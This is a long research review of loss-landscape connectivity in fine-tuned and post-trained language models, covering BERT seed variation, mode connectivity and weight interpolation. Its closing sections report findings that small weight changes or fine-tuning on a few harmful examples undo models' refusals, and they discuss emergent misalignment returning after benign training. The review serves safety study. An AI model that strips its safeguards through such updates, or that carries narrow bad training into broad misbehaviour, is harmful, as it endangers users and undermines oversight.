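Results from language models had already given reason for doubt. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT on MNLI, a task in which the model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of a new output layer. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary MNLI questions, but their scores varied far more on HANS, a test in which shortcuts such as matching words give the wrong answer. On HANS sentences with the subject and object swapped, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%.

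McCoy and colleagues suspected that the loss surface has many equally attractive minima. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Jeevesh Juneja and colleagues tested this by interpolating between every pair of the 100 models. They also fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT to judge whether two questions mean the same thing (QQP) and 48 to judge whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA).

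Juneja and colleagues measured the loss at every tenth of each line, using 512 ordinary examples, and calculated a convexity gap. This is the largest loss barrier on any part of the line, so it also detects a hill that the usual formula misses. For example, if the loss at five evenly spaced points is 0.5, 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5, there is no barrier measured from the two ends, but the middle stretch has one of 0.1. They then used the gaps as distances to group the models into two clusters per task, with small gaps within clusters and larger ones between them.

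| Task | Ordinary data, larger cluster | Ordinary data, smaller cluster | Shifted data, larger cluster | Shifted data, smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (accuracy) | 84.4% | 83.9% | 30.1% | 9.6% |
| QQP (F1) | 0.879 | 0.872 | 0.436 | 0.424 |
| CoLA (correlation) | 0.601 | 0.600 | 0.537 | 0.576 |

F1 combines how many duplicates a model finds with how often it is right when it reports one. A perfect model would score highest on all three measures. The smaller cluster contained 12 models on MNLI and one on CoLA.

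### One pair of models

An ordinary question for the MNLI models is whether "Finally she turned back to him" implies "She turned to him". It does, and a model can get this right either by following the grammar or by noticing that the words match. On 1,000 ordinary questions, an average model from the larger MNLI cluster gets about 844 right, and an average model from the other cluster gets about 839.

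A HANS question asks whether "The doctor visited the lawyer" implies "The lawyer visited the doctor". The answer is no, even though the two sentences use the same words. On 1,000 similar questions, the first model gets about 301 right and the second about 96. Guessing would get about 500 right, so both models do worse than chance, though the first is misled by matching words less often.

Averaging the weights of two fine-tuned models from different basins tends to produce a network that does worse than either on ordinary questions. Juneja and colleagues show this with the five best and five worst models on the word-matching part of HANS. Models within each group were well connected, but straight lines through weight space from a model in one group to a model in the other crossed higher loss.

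Models in the larger cluster more often make a different mistake, concluding from "If the artist slept, the actor ran" that the artist slept. A model may have to recognize "the artist slept" as a complete clause to make this mistake, so the researchers call the larger cluster syntax-aware. They compare the smaller cluster to a bag of words, which ignores word order, but this comparison is imprecise. A model that only checked for matching words would also conclude that the artist slept, so models in the smaller cluster must use something else too, perhaps the presence of words like "if".

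### How closely basins match strategies

The link between basin and strategy is strongest on MNLI. None of the 12 models in the smaller cluster scored above about 16% on the word-matching part of HANS. The sharpness of the minimum, a common explanation for differences in generalization, predicted these scores much worse than the clusters did. The clusters also appeared when Juneja and colleagues used training loss. They searched for a better ordering of the units within each attention head and found nothing to reorder.

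*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) overstates the match when it describes dividing the 100 models by HANS score as essentially equivalent to dividing them by connectivity. Scores in the larger cluster had a standard deviation of 11 percentage points, and Juneja and colleagues report that cluster membership explains only some of the low scores.

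On QQP, the two clusters differ by only 0.012 on the shifted data, and they separate more cleanly on ordinary data. The basins there may reflect how well a model learned the task rather than which shortcut it uses. But Juneja and colleagues used the same ordinary validation set to find the clusters and score the models, which could exaggerate that link. Small differences between seeds often disappear on new data. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) fine-tuned BERT-base 1,000 times on another paraphrase task, and the runs that scored in the top 15% on the validation set beat the average run on the test set by only 0.09 percentage points.

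Distance in weight space predicted generalization about as well as the convexity gap did, and loss barriers tend to grow with distance. But Juneja and colleagues found that the gap generally rose faster with distance for models in different clusters than for models in the same cluster, which is some evidence that distance alone doesn't explain the clusters.

Measuring loss only along lines between pairs of models also makes each basin look simpler than it is. On planes through three models from the same cluster, the loss rose somewhat in the middle, though less than on planes through both clusters. In the image classifiers of Yunis, Patel and colleagues, by contrast, mixtures of several late-branching siblings almost always had lower loss than the siblings themselves.

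### Different mechanisms joined by curves

The two kinds of BERT model lie in the same connected region, despite the barrier on the straight line between them. Juneja and colleagues easily found a curved path between the two kinds along which ordinary loss stayed nearly constant. Performance on HANS got worse along part of that path, so even a path with flat loss can pass through networks that generalize badly.

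In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) found the same geometry in image classifiers they had trained to use different information. They added a small square to CIFAR-10 pictures, whose position indicated the class. Networks trained with the square relied on it, and networks trained without it used the picture. There was a loss barrier on the straight line between the two kinds of network, even after permutation alignment, but a quadratic curve joined them at low loss.

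They conjecture that if two networks have a barrier between them after accounting for symmetries, the networks must use different mechanisms, meaning that some change to the input, such as moving the square, affects one network's performance but not the other's. The converse need not hold, since networks with different mechanisms may still be linearly connected. The conjecture is hard to refute because two networks that respond alike to every change tried might respond differently to the next one.

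Lubana and colleagues trained networks on data where 60% of the pictures had a square indicating their class, then fine-tuned them on 2,500 pictures without it. At a medium learning rate, the networks reached 75.7% accuracy on pictures without the square, but accuracy fell to 23.6% when the square was in a random position. When the researchers replaced a picture with one from another class but left the square in place, the networks still predicted the square's class 83.4% of the time. In comparable experiments, fine-tuning at small and medium learning rates usually left the network linearly connected to its pretrained version, whereas a large learning rate produced a barrier between the two and removed the dependence on the square.

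They then added two terms to the fine-tuning loss, one rewarding a barrier between the new network and the old, and the other rewarding similar internal representations of pictures with and without the square. Accuracy with a randomly placed square rose to 73.4%. Both terms were needed for this result, so leaving the linear basin was not enough to make the network use the desired mechanism.

### How much pretraining it takes

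The amount of pretraining also affects whether fine-tuned copies stay connected. In *Exploring Mode Connectivity for Pre-trained Language Models*, Qin, Qian and colleagues (2022) pretrained RoBERTa-base, a model with BERT's architecture, from scratch and fine-tuned pairs of copies on MNLI from successive checkpoints. Accuracy dropped between copies from the earliest checkpoints, but not once the checkpoint had more than 6,250 steps of pretraining, about 5% of the computation used for BERT. Pretraining also brought models fine-tuned on different tasks closer together. At 60,000 steps, every point on the line between a model fine-tuned on MNLI and one fine-tuned on movie reviews did reasonably well on at least one of the two tasks.

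This fits the idea that pretraining commits a model to a basin early, but it conflicts with the results for BERT and with the perturbation experiments of Kwok and colleagues, where later pretraining checkpoints sometimes gave larger barriers. Qin, Qian and colleagues stopped at about half of BERT's pretraining computation, so they would have missed any loss of stability after that.

The number of pairs matters even more. With clusters of 88 and 12 models, 1,056 of the 4,950 pairs, or 21%, contain one model from each cluster. Qin, Qian and colleagues averaged three repetitions of each experiment. If their models split in the same proportions as BERT, three random pairs would include no pair from different clusters about half the time. The small basin on CoLA would be even harder to find, since only 4% of pairs include the outlier.

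Juneja and colleagues also fine-tuned fully trained RoBERTa models on MNLI. These models generalized better on HANS than the BERT models and formed no clear clusters, but the gaps between them were about as large as those between the BERT models. More pretraining may therefore keep models from splitting sharply between two strategies without making the fine-tuning loss bowl-shaped.

### The part played by the new output layer

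BERT needs a new output layer for each of these tasks, and that layer's random starting weights may cause much of the split. Early in fine-tuning, gradients reach the pretrained weights through this layer, so different random layers push those weights in different directions. When Juneja and colleagues trained the output layer alone before fine-tuning the whole network, the convexity gaps shrank and the strong clusters disappeared, though a slight outlier remained.

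The two-weight valley, with loss (w₁w₂ − 1)²/2, shows how this can happen. Let w₁ be the pretrained part of the network and w₂ the new output layer. Starting near the origin with very small steps, training ends on the branch where both weights are positive if w₁ + w₂ starts above zero, and on the other branch if it starts below. If pretraining has left w₁ at 0.05, starting values of 0.1 and −0.1 for w₂ lead to different branches. If w₁ is frozen at 0.05 while w₂ trains alone, w₂ reaches 20 from either start, and full fine-tuning then begins from the same point in both runs. With a stronger pretrained feature, such as w₁ = 1, both starting values of w₂ lead to the positive branch even without freezing w₁.

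A new layer makes a split more likely but probably isn't required. T5 normally writes its answers as text, so it needs no new output layer, and copies of T5-base stayed connected in the main fine-tuning experiments of Qin, Qian and colleagues. When they instead froze the pretrained weights and trained small added modules called adapters, different random starting weights for the adapters led to barriers, although curves of low loss still joined the end points. But the CoLA models appear to have differed only in data order, and one of the 48 still left the main basin. Kwok and colleagues also found barriers when fine-tuning OLMo-1B on mathematics problems, a task that a text-generating model can learn with its existing output layer.

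Studies of generalization are also hard to compare because only some add a new output layer. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) contrasts work in which randomly initialized output layers distorted a model's features with more recent work that found strong generalization. The recent studies phrased the task as text to complete, so they did not add such a layer.

### What pretraining leaves open

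Pretraining can leave some models much closer than others to a point where fine-tuning could take them into different basins. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small transformers on statements about the relative positions of cities, varying only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each model to calculate angles between cities that were either all in the Americas or all outside them, and tested it on combinations that mixed the two groups. The final pretraining losses were within 5% of one another, but accuracy on the mixed combinations ranged from 7% to 50%.

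Yang and Park also fine-tuned seven of these models with 14 data orders each. The order had a large effect on models near the boundary between generalizing well and generalizing badly, and little effect on the others. They did not measure loss barriers in these comparisons, but their results suggest a way to reconcile the studies of language models. The original BERT may be close enough to the boundary on MNLI that small differences in fine-tuning change its strategy, while other pretrained models may be far enough from it to give consistent results.

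A model's response to fine-tuning can also change late in pretraining. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied the same fine-tuning to many checkpoints of OLMo3, a recent open language model. In one test, they trained each checkpoint on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function and then asked it what the function was. Success rose and fell suddenly from checkpoint to checkpoint, and the effect of fine-tuning on insecure code changed direction. The researchers averaged over four seeds, so chance in a single fine-tuning run is unlikely to explain these changes. Pretraining loss and ordinary benchmark scores looked stable throughout, so a model can keep changing in ways that matter for fine-tuning without any visible sign that it has left its basin.

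The BERT copies shared every step of pretraining but still reached different linear basins of the MNLI loss, so pretraining had not fixed the basin in which fine-tuning would end. This counts against one version of early commitment, but it does not show that any copy left the basin of the *pretraining* loss.

An example with two weights, x and y, shows that one of these claims can be true without the other. Let the pretraining loss be x² and the fine-tuning loss (y² − 1)². If pretraining ends at (0, 0), a little noise sends some fine-tuning runs to (0, 1) and others to (0, −1). The fine-tuning loss has a barrier of 1 between these two points, but the pretraining loss is zero all along the line connecting them. To find out whether the fine-tuned copies of BERT left their pretraining basin, researchers would have to measure the loss for predicting hidden words at points along the line from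 the pretrained weights to each copy's weights.

### When a fine-tuning run settles

Juneja and colleagues examined timing only on QQP, comparing the models at three stages of fine-tuning. Models near the middle of either cluster moved further into it as training continued, while some near the edge of the smaller cluster drifted toward the larger one. Most runs therefore seem to settle into a basin well before fine-tuning ends, but a few settle later. The effect of training the output layer first suggests that the earliest steps strongly influence which basin a run reaches.

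Some runs may never settle on one solution. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small transformers from scratch, with 50 seeds for each mixture of data. They used the same question-forming task as Zhao and colleagues, in which a grammatical rule and a word-order rule both fit the training questions. Every stable run ended up applying one rule throughout, with 0% or 100% accuracy on sentences where the rules disagree. Other runs swung between high and low accuracy on those sentences, while training loss and ordinary accuracy stayed steady. The solutions for the two rules may therefore lie in one connected region, since repeatedly crossing a high barrier between them should have visibly raised the loss. However, they did not report barriers between the two kinds of solution.

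A sibling test could show more precisely when a fine-tuned model commits to a basin. Researchers could copy a BERT model at several points during fine-tuning on MNLI, continue training the copies with different data orders, and find the earliest point after which they always end in the same cluster. Because the copies would start with the same output layer, any later split would have to come from the order of the data.

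## Whether post-training moves a model out of its pretrained basin

The fine-tuned copies of BERT reached different basins of a new task's loss, but this doesn't show whether any of them left the basin of the pretraining loss. Post-training raises the same question for current language models.

Developers use three main kinds of post-training. Supervised tuning trains the model on example answers, with the same next-token loss as pretraining. Preference training takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the better one more likely, commonly through direct preference optimization (DPO). In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training raises the probability of those that earn a high reward. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a standard method for reasoning tasks, compares each answer's reward with the average for several answers to the same question.

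In *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, Song and Zheng (2026) state the usual view that fine-tuning changes a model too little to move it out of its pretrained basin. They support this by citing work on connectivity by Frankle and colleagues, but those experiments used image classifiers trained from scratch.

### What to measure, and between which models

Whether two models share a basin can depend on the measure. Pretraining loss is the right measure of whether a model has left its pretrained basin. Task accuracy shows whether mixtures of two models can still do a task, but it can stay high even when loss rises. A measure of safe behaviour, such as the share of harmful requests a model refuses, can change sharply where the other two barely change.

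GRPO's training loss is little use for this purpose because it is near zero for good and bad models alike. The method subtracts the group's average reward from the reward of each answer, so the positive and negative terms roughly cancel for answers the model has just written. Researchers measure reward or accuracy instead.

Only a line from the base model to its post-trained version compares the model before and after post-training. A line between two post-trained versions can't show whether they left the original basin together. For example, with the one-weight loss (θ−1)²(θ+1)² from earlier, the base model could be at −1 and two tuned models at 0.99 and 1.01. There is almost no barrier between the tuned models, but a barrier of about 1 separates each of them from the base model.

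### From the base model to the tuned one

*Linear Interpolation In Parameter Space is Good Enough for Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2022) found that mixtures of pretrained and fine-tuned models worked surprisingly well. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (Wang, 2026) measured the loss of such mixtures on Wikipedia text, at 11 points between the base and instruction-tuned versions of several open models. In four of them, with 1.5 to 8 billion weights, the loss fell steadily from the tuned end to the base end. The loss at the two ends differed by only 0.04 to 0.09, so any barrier on these lines must be smaller than that.

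This is the best direct evidence that ordinary post-training keeps a model in its pretrained basin, because it compares the model before and after post-training and uses a loss close to the pretraining loss. The table adds three more cases. The relative change is the size of the weight change divided by the size of the base weights, averaged over layers.

| Base model and its descendant | Relative change in weights | Highest loss on the line, minus the descendant's loss |
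|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 0.006 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 0.015 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 0.045 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, instruction-tuned | 0.156 | 2.68 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, further trained on code | 0.36 | 6.73 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, further trained on mathematics | 0.47 | 7.75 |

The figure for Llama-3.2-1B probably isn't a barrier, because the loss peaks at one end of the line rather than between the two models. It climbs from 3.22 at the tuned end to 5.91 at the base end. It would also be strange for a base model to predict Wikipedia so much worse than its tuned version. Wang describes mixing the transformer's main layers. If the input and output layers kept their tuned values throughout, the "base" end was a hybrid of two models, and its high loss is weak evidence about the real base model. The same doubt applies to the last two rows,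 although separate measurements confirm the result for code.

Wang also checked whether post-training changed the order of the hidden units. In one layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the base and tuned weights had a cosine similarity of almost 1. Shuffling the hidden units left the layer's function unchanged but cut the similarity to 0.002. Post-training had therefore not reordered the units, so comparing the base and tuned weights doesn't require permutation alignment.

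Longer supervised tuning did not produce a barrier either. In *Task Vector Descent*, Baumann, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) trained SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct on mathematics problems and interpolated between the starting model and each of 15 checkpoints, the last at step 20,000. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics varied smoothly along every line. However, the starting model had already been post-trained, so none of the lines started from the pretrained weights.

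Baumann and colleagues also trained models on one task at a time and, after each stretch of training, moved the weights only part of the way to their new values. For both supervised tuning and GRPO, an intermediate fraction gave better average performance across tasks than the full update, and the best fraction for GRPO was 0.6. A high barrier between the start and end of each stretch would have made most of these partial moves harmful. The starting model was again instruction-tuned, with 3 billion weights.

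For preference training, the evidence includes points beyond the tuned model. *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* (2024) starts from a supervised model with weights θ₀ and its preference-trained version θ₁, and continues along the same line to

θ₂ = θ₁ + α(θ₁ − θ₀)

The method assumes that alignment with human preferences keeps improving for some distance past θ₁, and the researchers found that this simple form already worked well. The assumption would be unlikely to hold if θ₁ lay just across a loss ridge from θ₀, but success past θ₁ does not measure the loss between the two.

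Mixing can also recover calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, after tuning has damaged it. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merged pretrained and instruction-tuned weights and obtained better combinations of alignment and calibration. Its theoretical explanation assumes linear connectivity, following Frankle and colleagues, so only the useful mixtures are evidence of connectivity.

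### After trillions of further tokens

Qwen2.5-Coder began as the Qwen2.5 base model and then trained on about 5.5 trillion more tokens, mostly code. This is continued pretraining, not post-training, but it shows that starting from a pretrained model does not guarantee staying in its basin. Baumann and colleagues tested mixtures of the two models at three sizes, and at every size the mixtures did worse than both originals. The 7-billion-weight models gave these results:

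| Model | Programming problems solved | Average score on four general tests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 base | 63.4% | 68.8% |
| Mixture, 40% of the way to Coder | 18.2% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 68.8% | 65.1% |

Both models can program but the mixture mostly can't, so there is a barrier in task performance between them. Reordered hidden units are an unlikely cause. Wang found a cosine similarity of about 0.64 between the 7-billion-weight base and Coder models, far above the 0.002 that shuffling produced, so most units probably still correspond. Other symmetries could account for part of the barrier, and a curved path between the models may still avoid it.

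The amount of further training seems to matter more than its kind. *Recyclable Tuning for Continual Pre-training* (2023) continued pretraining a smaller language model on new domains, for up to 12,500 steps in one experiment. After fine-tuning on a chemistry task, interpolations between the original and updated models did only slightly worse near the midpoint, and far better than interpolations between independently pretrained models. Continued pretraining can move a model out of its original linear basin somewhere between thousands of steps and trillions of tokens. Interpolating from the base model to successive checkpoints of a long run would show whether the model leaves gradually or at a recognizable point.

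### Two post-trained models

Most connectivity results for post-training compare two tuned models with each other. *Rewarded soups* (2023) averaged LLaMA models trained on different rewards with reinforcement learning from human feedback, and found that the averaged models gave a range of good trade-offs between the rewards. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) interpolated between two coding models trained by reinforcement learning with different automatic checks. The share of problems solved stayed nearly flat along the line between them, but the failures changed from programs that exceeded their time or memory limits to programs that gave wrong answers.

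Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) report the largest difference in update size in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*. They compared GRPO with evolution strategies, a method that needs no gradients. Each iteration of evolution strategies makes 30 randomly altered copies of the weights, scores each copy on the task, and moves the weights toward the changes that scored well. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with each method on four tasks in sequence: an arithmetic game, mathematics, chemistry and reading comprehension.

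Evolution strategies and GRPO reached similar accuracy through very different weight updates. After all four tasks, evolution strategies had moved the weights 173 units from the start and GRPO only 1.84, in nearly perpendicular directions. Hoy and colleagues then measured accuracy at five points on the line between the two models, including the endpoints, and found no significant drop. Some of the intermediate points had higher accuracy than either endpoint.

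Their theory explains why the first update was so large. Most weight directions hardly affect the score, so evolution strategies wander at random along them, and the distance travelled should be about

α·√(dT/N)

where α is the learning rate, d the number of weights, T the number of iterations and N the number of copies. With α = 0.00075, 4 billion weights, 400 iterations and 30 copies, this gives 173.2, against a measured 173.0. Nearly all the movement is therefore what a random walk would produce, and only a small part of it teaches the model anything.

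This makes the flat line less surprising and less informative about GRPO. The GRPO model is so close to the starting model that a line from either one to the other trained model is almost the same. The points measured on the line are about 43 units apart, more than 20 times the distance GRPO moved, so they could not have revealed a narrow hill between the starting model and the GRPO model. Hoy and colleagues partly filled this gap by moving from the starting model in the GRPO direction. Accuracy rose quickly to the trained level, then fell soon after passing it. When they moved in the other model's direction, accuracy rose much more gradually.

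The experiment is good evidence that a model can move a long way without a barrier in task accuracy. It doesn't show whether there is a barrier between the pretrained weights and the final model, because the starting model had already been through post-training. The long move also came with a loss on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Over the four tasks, MMLU accuracy fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with evolution strategies but rose slightly with GRPO.

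Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, ran a connectivity test on far more models, but in a much smaller space. They froze each model and trained only a shift, which is one vector per layer added to the model's internal state regardless of the input. Over 17 tasks and 18 models, shifts raised average accuracy from 62.0% to 74.6%, about the same as the 74.5% reached with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common method that trains small added matrices.

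The connectivity test used the same 18 models and nine behaviours, such as answering in a given language or returning the last word of the input. They trained shifts for the same behaviour from different random seeds, then tested five equally spaced points on the line between two of them. At the worst point on each line, the model kept a median of 99% of the improvement in the behaviour. Shifts trained on different sources of answers in French, German and Spanish were also connected.

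A shift is equivalent to an extra set of bias weights, so these are lines in a kind of weight space. That space has only about 40,000 dimensions, though, and the model's 1.5 billion original weights all stay fixed. The result therefore can't show whether ordinary post-training, which changes every layer's weights, stays in one basin. Some pairs could also have a real drop, since 99% is only the median. The experiment does show that large changes in behaviour often need very little movement.

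One apparent counterexample is hard to interpret. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) interpolated between LoRA updates from several methods that train on stored answers, and measured the loss on correct final answers to mathematics problems. The loss changed steadily between supervised tuning and an offline version of GRPO, and between offline GRPO and a method called RIFT. From RIFT to DPO it rose steeply past the midpoint, which the paper calls a sharp barrier. But the losses it reports for that stretch (3.82, 7.06 and 8.64) only rise, so the size of any barrier depends on the loss at the DPO end.

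The measure also puts the DPO model at a disadvantage, because it scores an answer given immediately after the question, with no reasoning. The DPO model usually reasons first, and on one set of competition problems its correct solutions were almost five times as long as the supervised model's. A high loss may mean only that the model would not have answered so soon. Testing the mixtures on complete solutions would distinguish a failed merge from a change in style.

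### Sudden changes in behaviour

Safety research can use "basin" in a different sense. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) changed the weights of four aligned chat models in random directions and counted how often the models complied with harmful requests. Small changes made almost no difference, but past a certain size safety dropped abruptly, while general capability declined gradually. They call the region where this one kind of behaviour stays nearly constant a safety basin. Its edge need not be a barrier in the language modelling loss, and the models still wrote fluently after they had stopped refusing.

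Peng and colleagues also interpolated between the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B. The chat model was much safer than the base model, and safety stayed at the chat model's level for some distance around it. When given the chat model's prompt format, the base model often repeated the safety instructions, and the scoring program, which looked for typical refusal phrases, counted this as refusing.

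The plateau is also much narrower in some directions than in others. *AsFT* (2025) found that safety survives much larger changes along the line from the unaligned to the aligned weights than in harmful directions perpendicular to it. A small update in one of these harmful directions can therefore undo a model's refusals. Peng and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on ten harmful examples undid refusals in Llama-2-chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

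Behaviour can change this abruptly even when the loss keeps falling from the base model to the tuned one. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request with probability 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and z rises evenly from −10 at the base model to 10 at the tuned one. The loss on the refusal is the negative logarithm of that probability.

| Distance from base to tuned model | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
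| Refusal rate | 0.005% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 99.995% |
| Loss on the refusal | 10.0 | 2.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

About three quarters of the change in behaviour happens over a fifth of the distance, but there is no barrier. The shifts of Gröger and colleagues showed a milder version of this pattern. A typical shift produced half of its effect on behaviour at 61% of its full strength and nine tenths at 80%.

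Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive a similar effect for training. Let p be the probability that a partly written answer will end up aligned. To a first approximation, the effect of a small training step on alignment is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 1%. The same change in the model's output scores can therefore have about 25 times as much effect midway through the transition as near its start.

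This matters for emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues described in 2025. Fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad example can make a model misbehave on unrelated questions too. Neither the breadth nor the speed of this change is evidence that the model crossed a barrier to another solution. A sharp turn in the path of the weights would not show this either, because in the earlier linear network with two features, training turns from one pair of weights to the other while the loss falls throughout.

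Huang and colleagues fine-tuned base models on misaligned answers and then on benign ones, and a few steps of benign training removed most of the misbehaviour. They also trained models to be safe, reversed this with unsafe examples, and then repeated the safety training. For a fair comparison, they started the last stage from checkpoints about as safe as the original model. The longer the first round of safety training, the faster the models became safe again. The same held for emergent misalignment, which returned quickly after benign training had apparently removed it.

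Two models with the same safety score can thus differ in how fast they relearn, so the first round of training must have left a lasting trace in the weights. Huang and colleagues measured only behaviour and did no interpolation, so their results don't show whether the model stayed in the aligned basin or kept a short route back to it. Faster relearning also does not depend on basins. In the two-weight valley, no barrier separates the settings (0.32, 0.32) and (1, 0.1), and both give an output of about 0.1, but the output grows about five times as fast from the second.

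Their theory can't settle the matter either, because it assumes that how a training step on one example affects others stays roughly stable during fine-tuning. If this were exactly true, the model would behave like its linear approximation, and the cross-entropy loss would have no barrier between any two weight settings. Interpolating between the models from the first and last stages, and between each of them and the reversed model, would directly test whether they share a basin.

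### How large an update the evidence covers

For ordinary instruction tuning, the evidence favours a single linear basin containing the weights before and after tuning in four models whose weights moved by less than about 5%. Supervised tuning on one subject can continue for thousands of steps without a visible barrier in accuracy. The evidence that models stay in the basin during reinforcement learning is weaker, because the tests with GRPO started from instruction-tuned models, used small updates or short runs, and measured task performance instead of pretraining loss.

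These results can't be extended to everything developers call post-training. By Wang's measure, tuning changed the weights of Gemma-2-2B by 5% but those of the older Gemma-1-2B by 61%, which is more than Qwen2.5-1.5B changed when it was trained further on code. Wang did not interpolate between the base and tuned versions of Gemma-1-2B. The size of the change alone would not predict whether there is a barrier between them, since evolution strategies moved a model about 94 times as far as GRPO with no barrier in accuracy. Still, a model that changed this much would be the first kind to check.

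Long reinforcement learning runs are the other obvious place to look for a model leaving its pretrained basin. The most useful test would measure both pretraining loss and task reward along straight lines in weight space from the base model to successive checkpoints from the run. If the reward dipped partway along a line but the pretraining loss had no bump, the model would have changed how it solves the task without leaving the basin.
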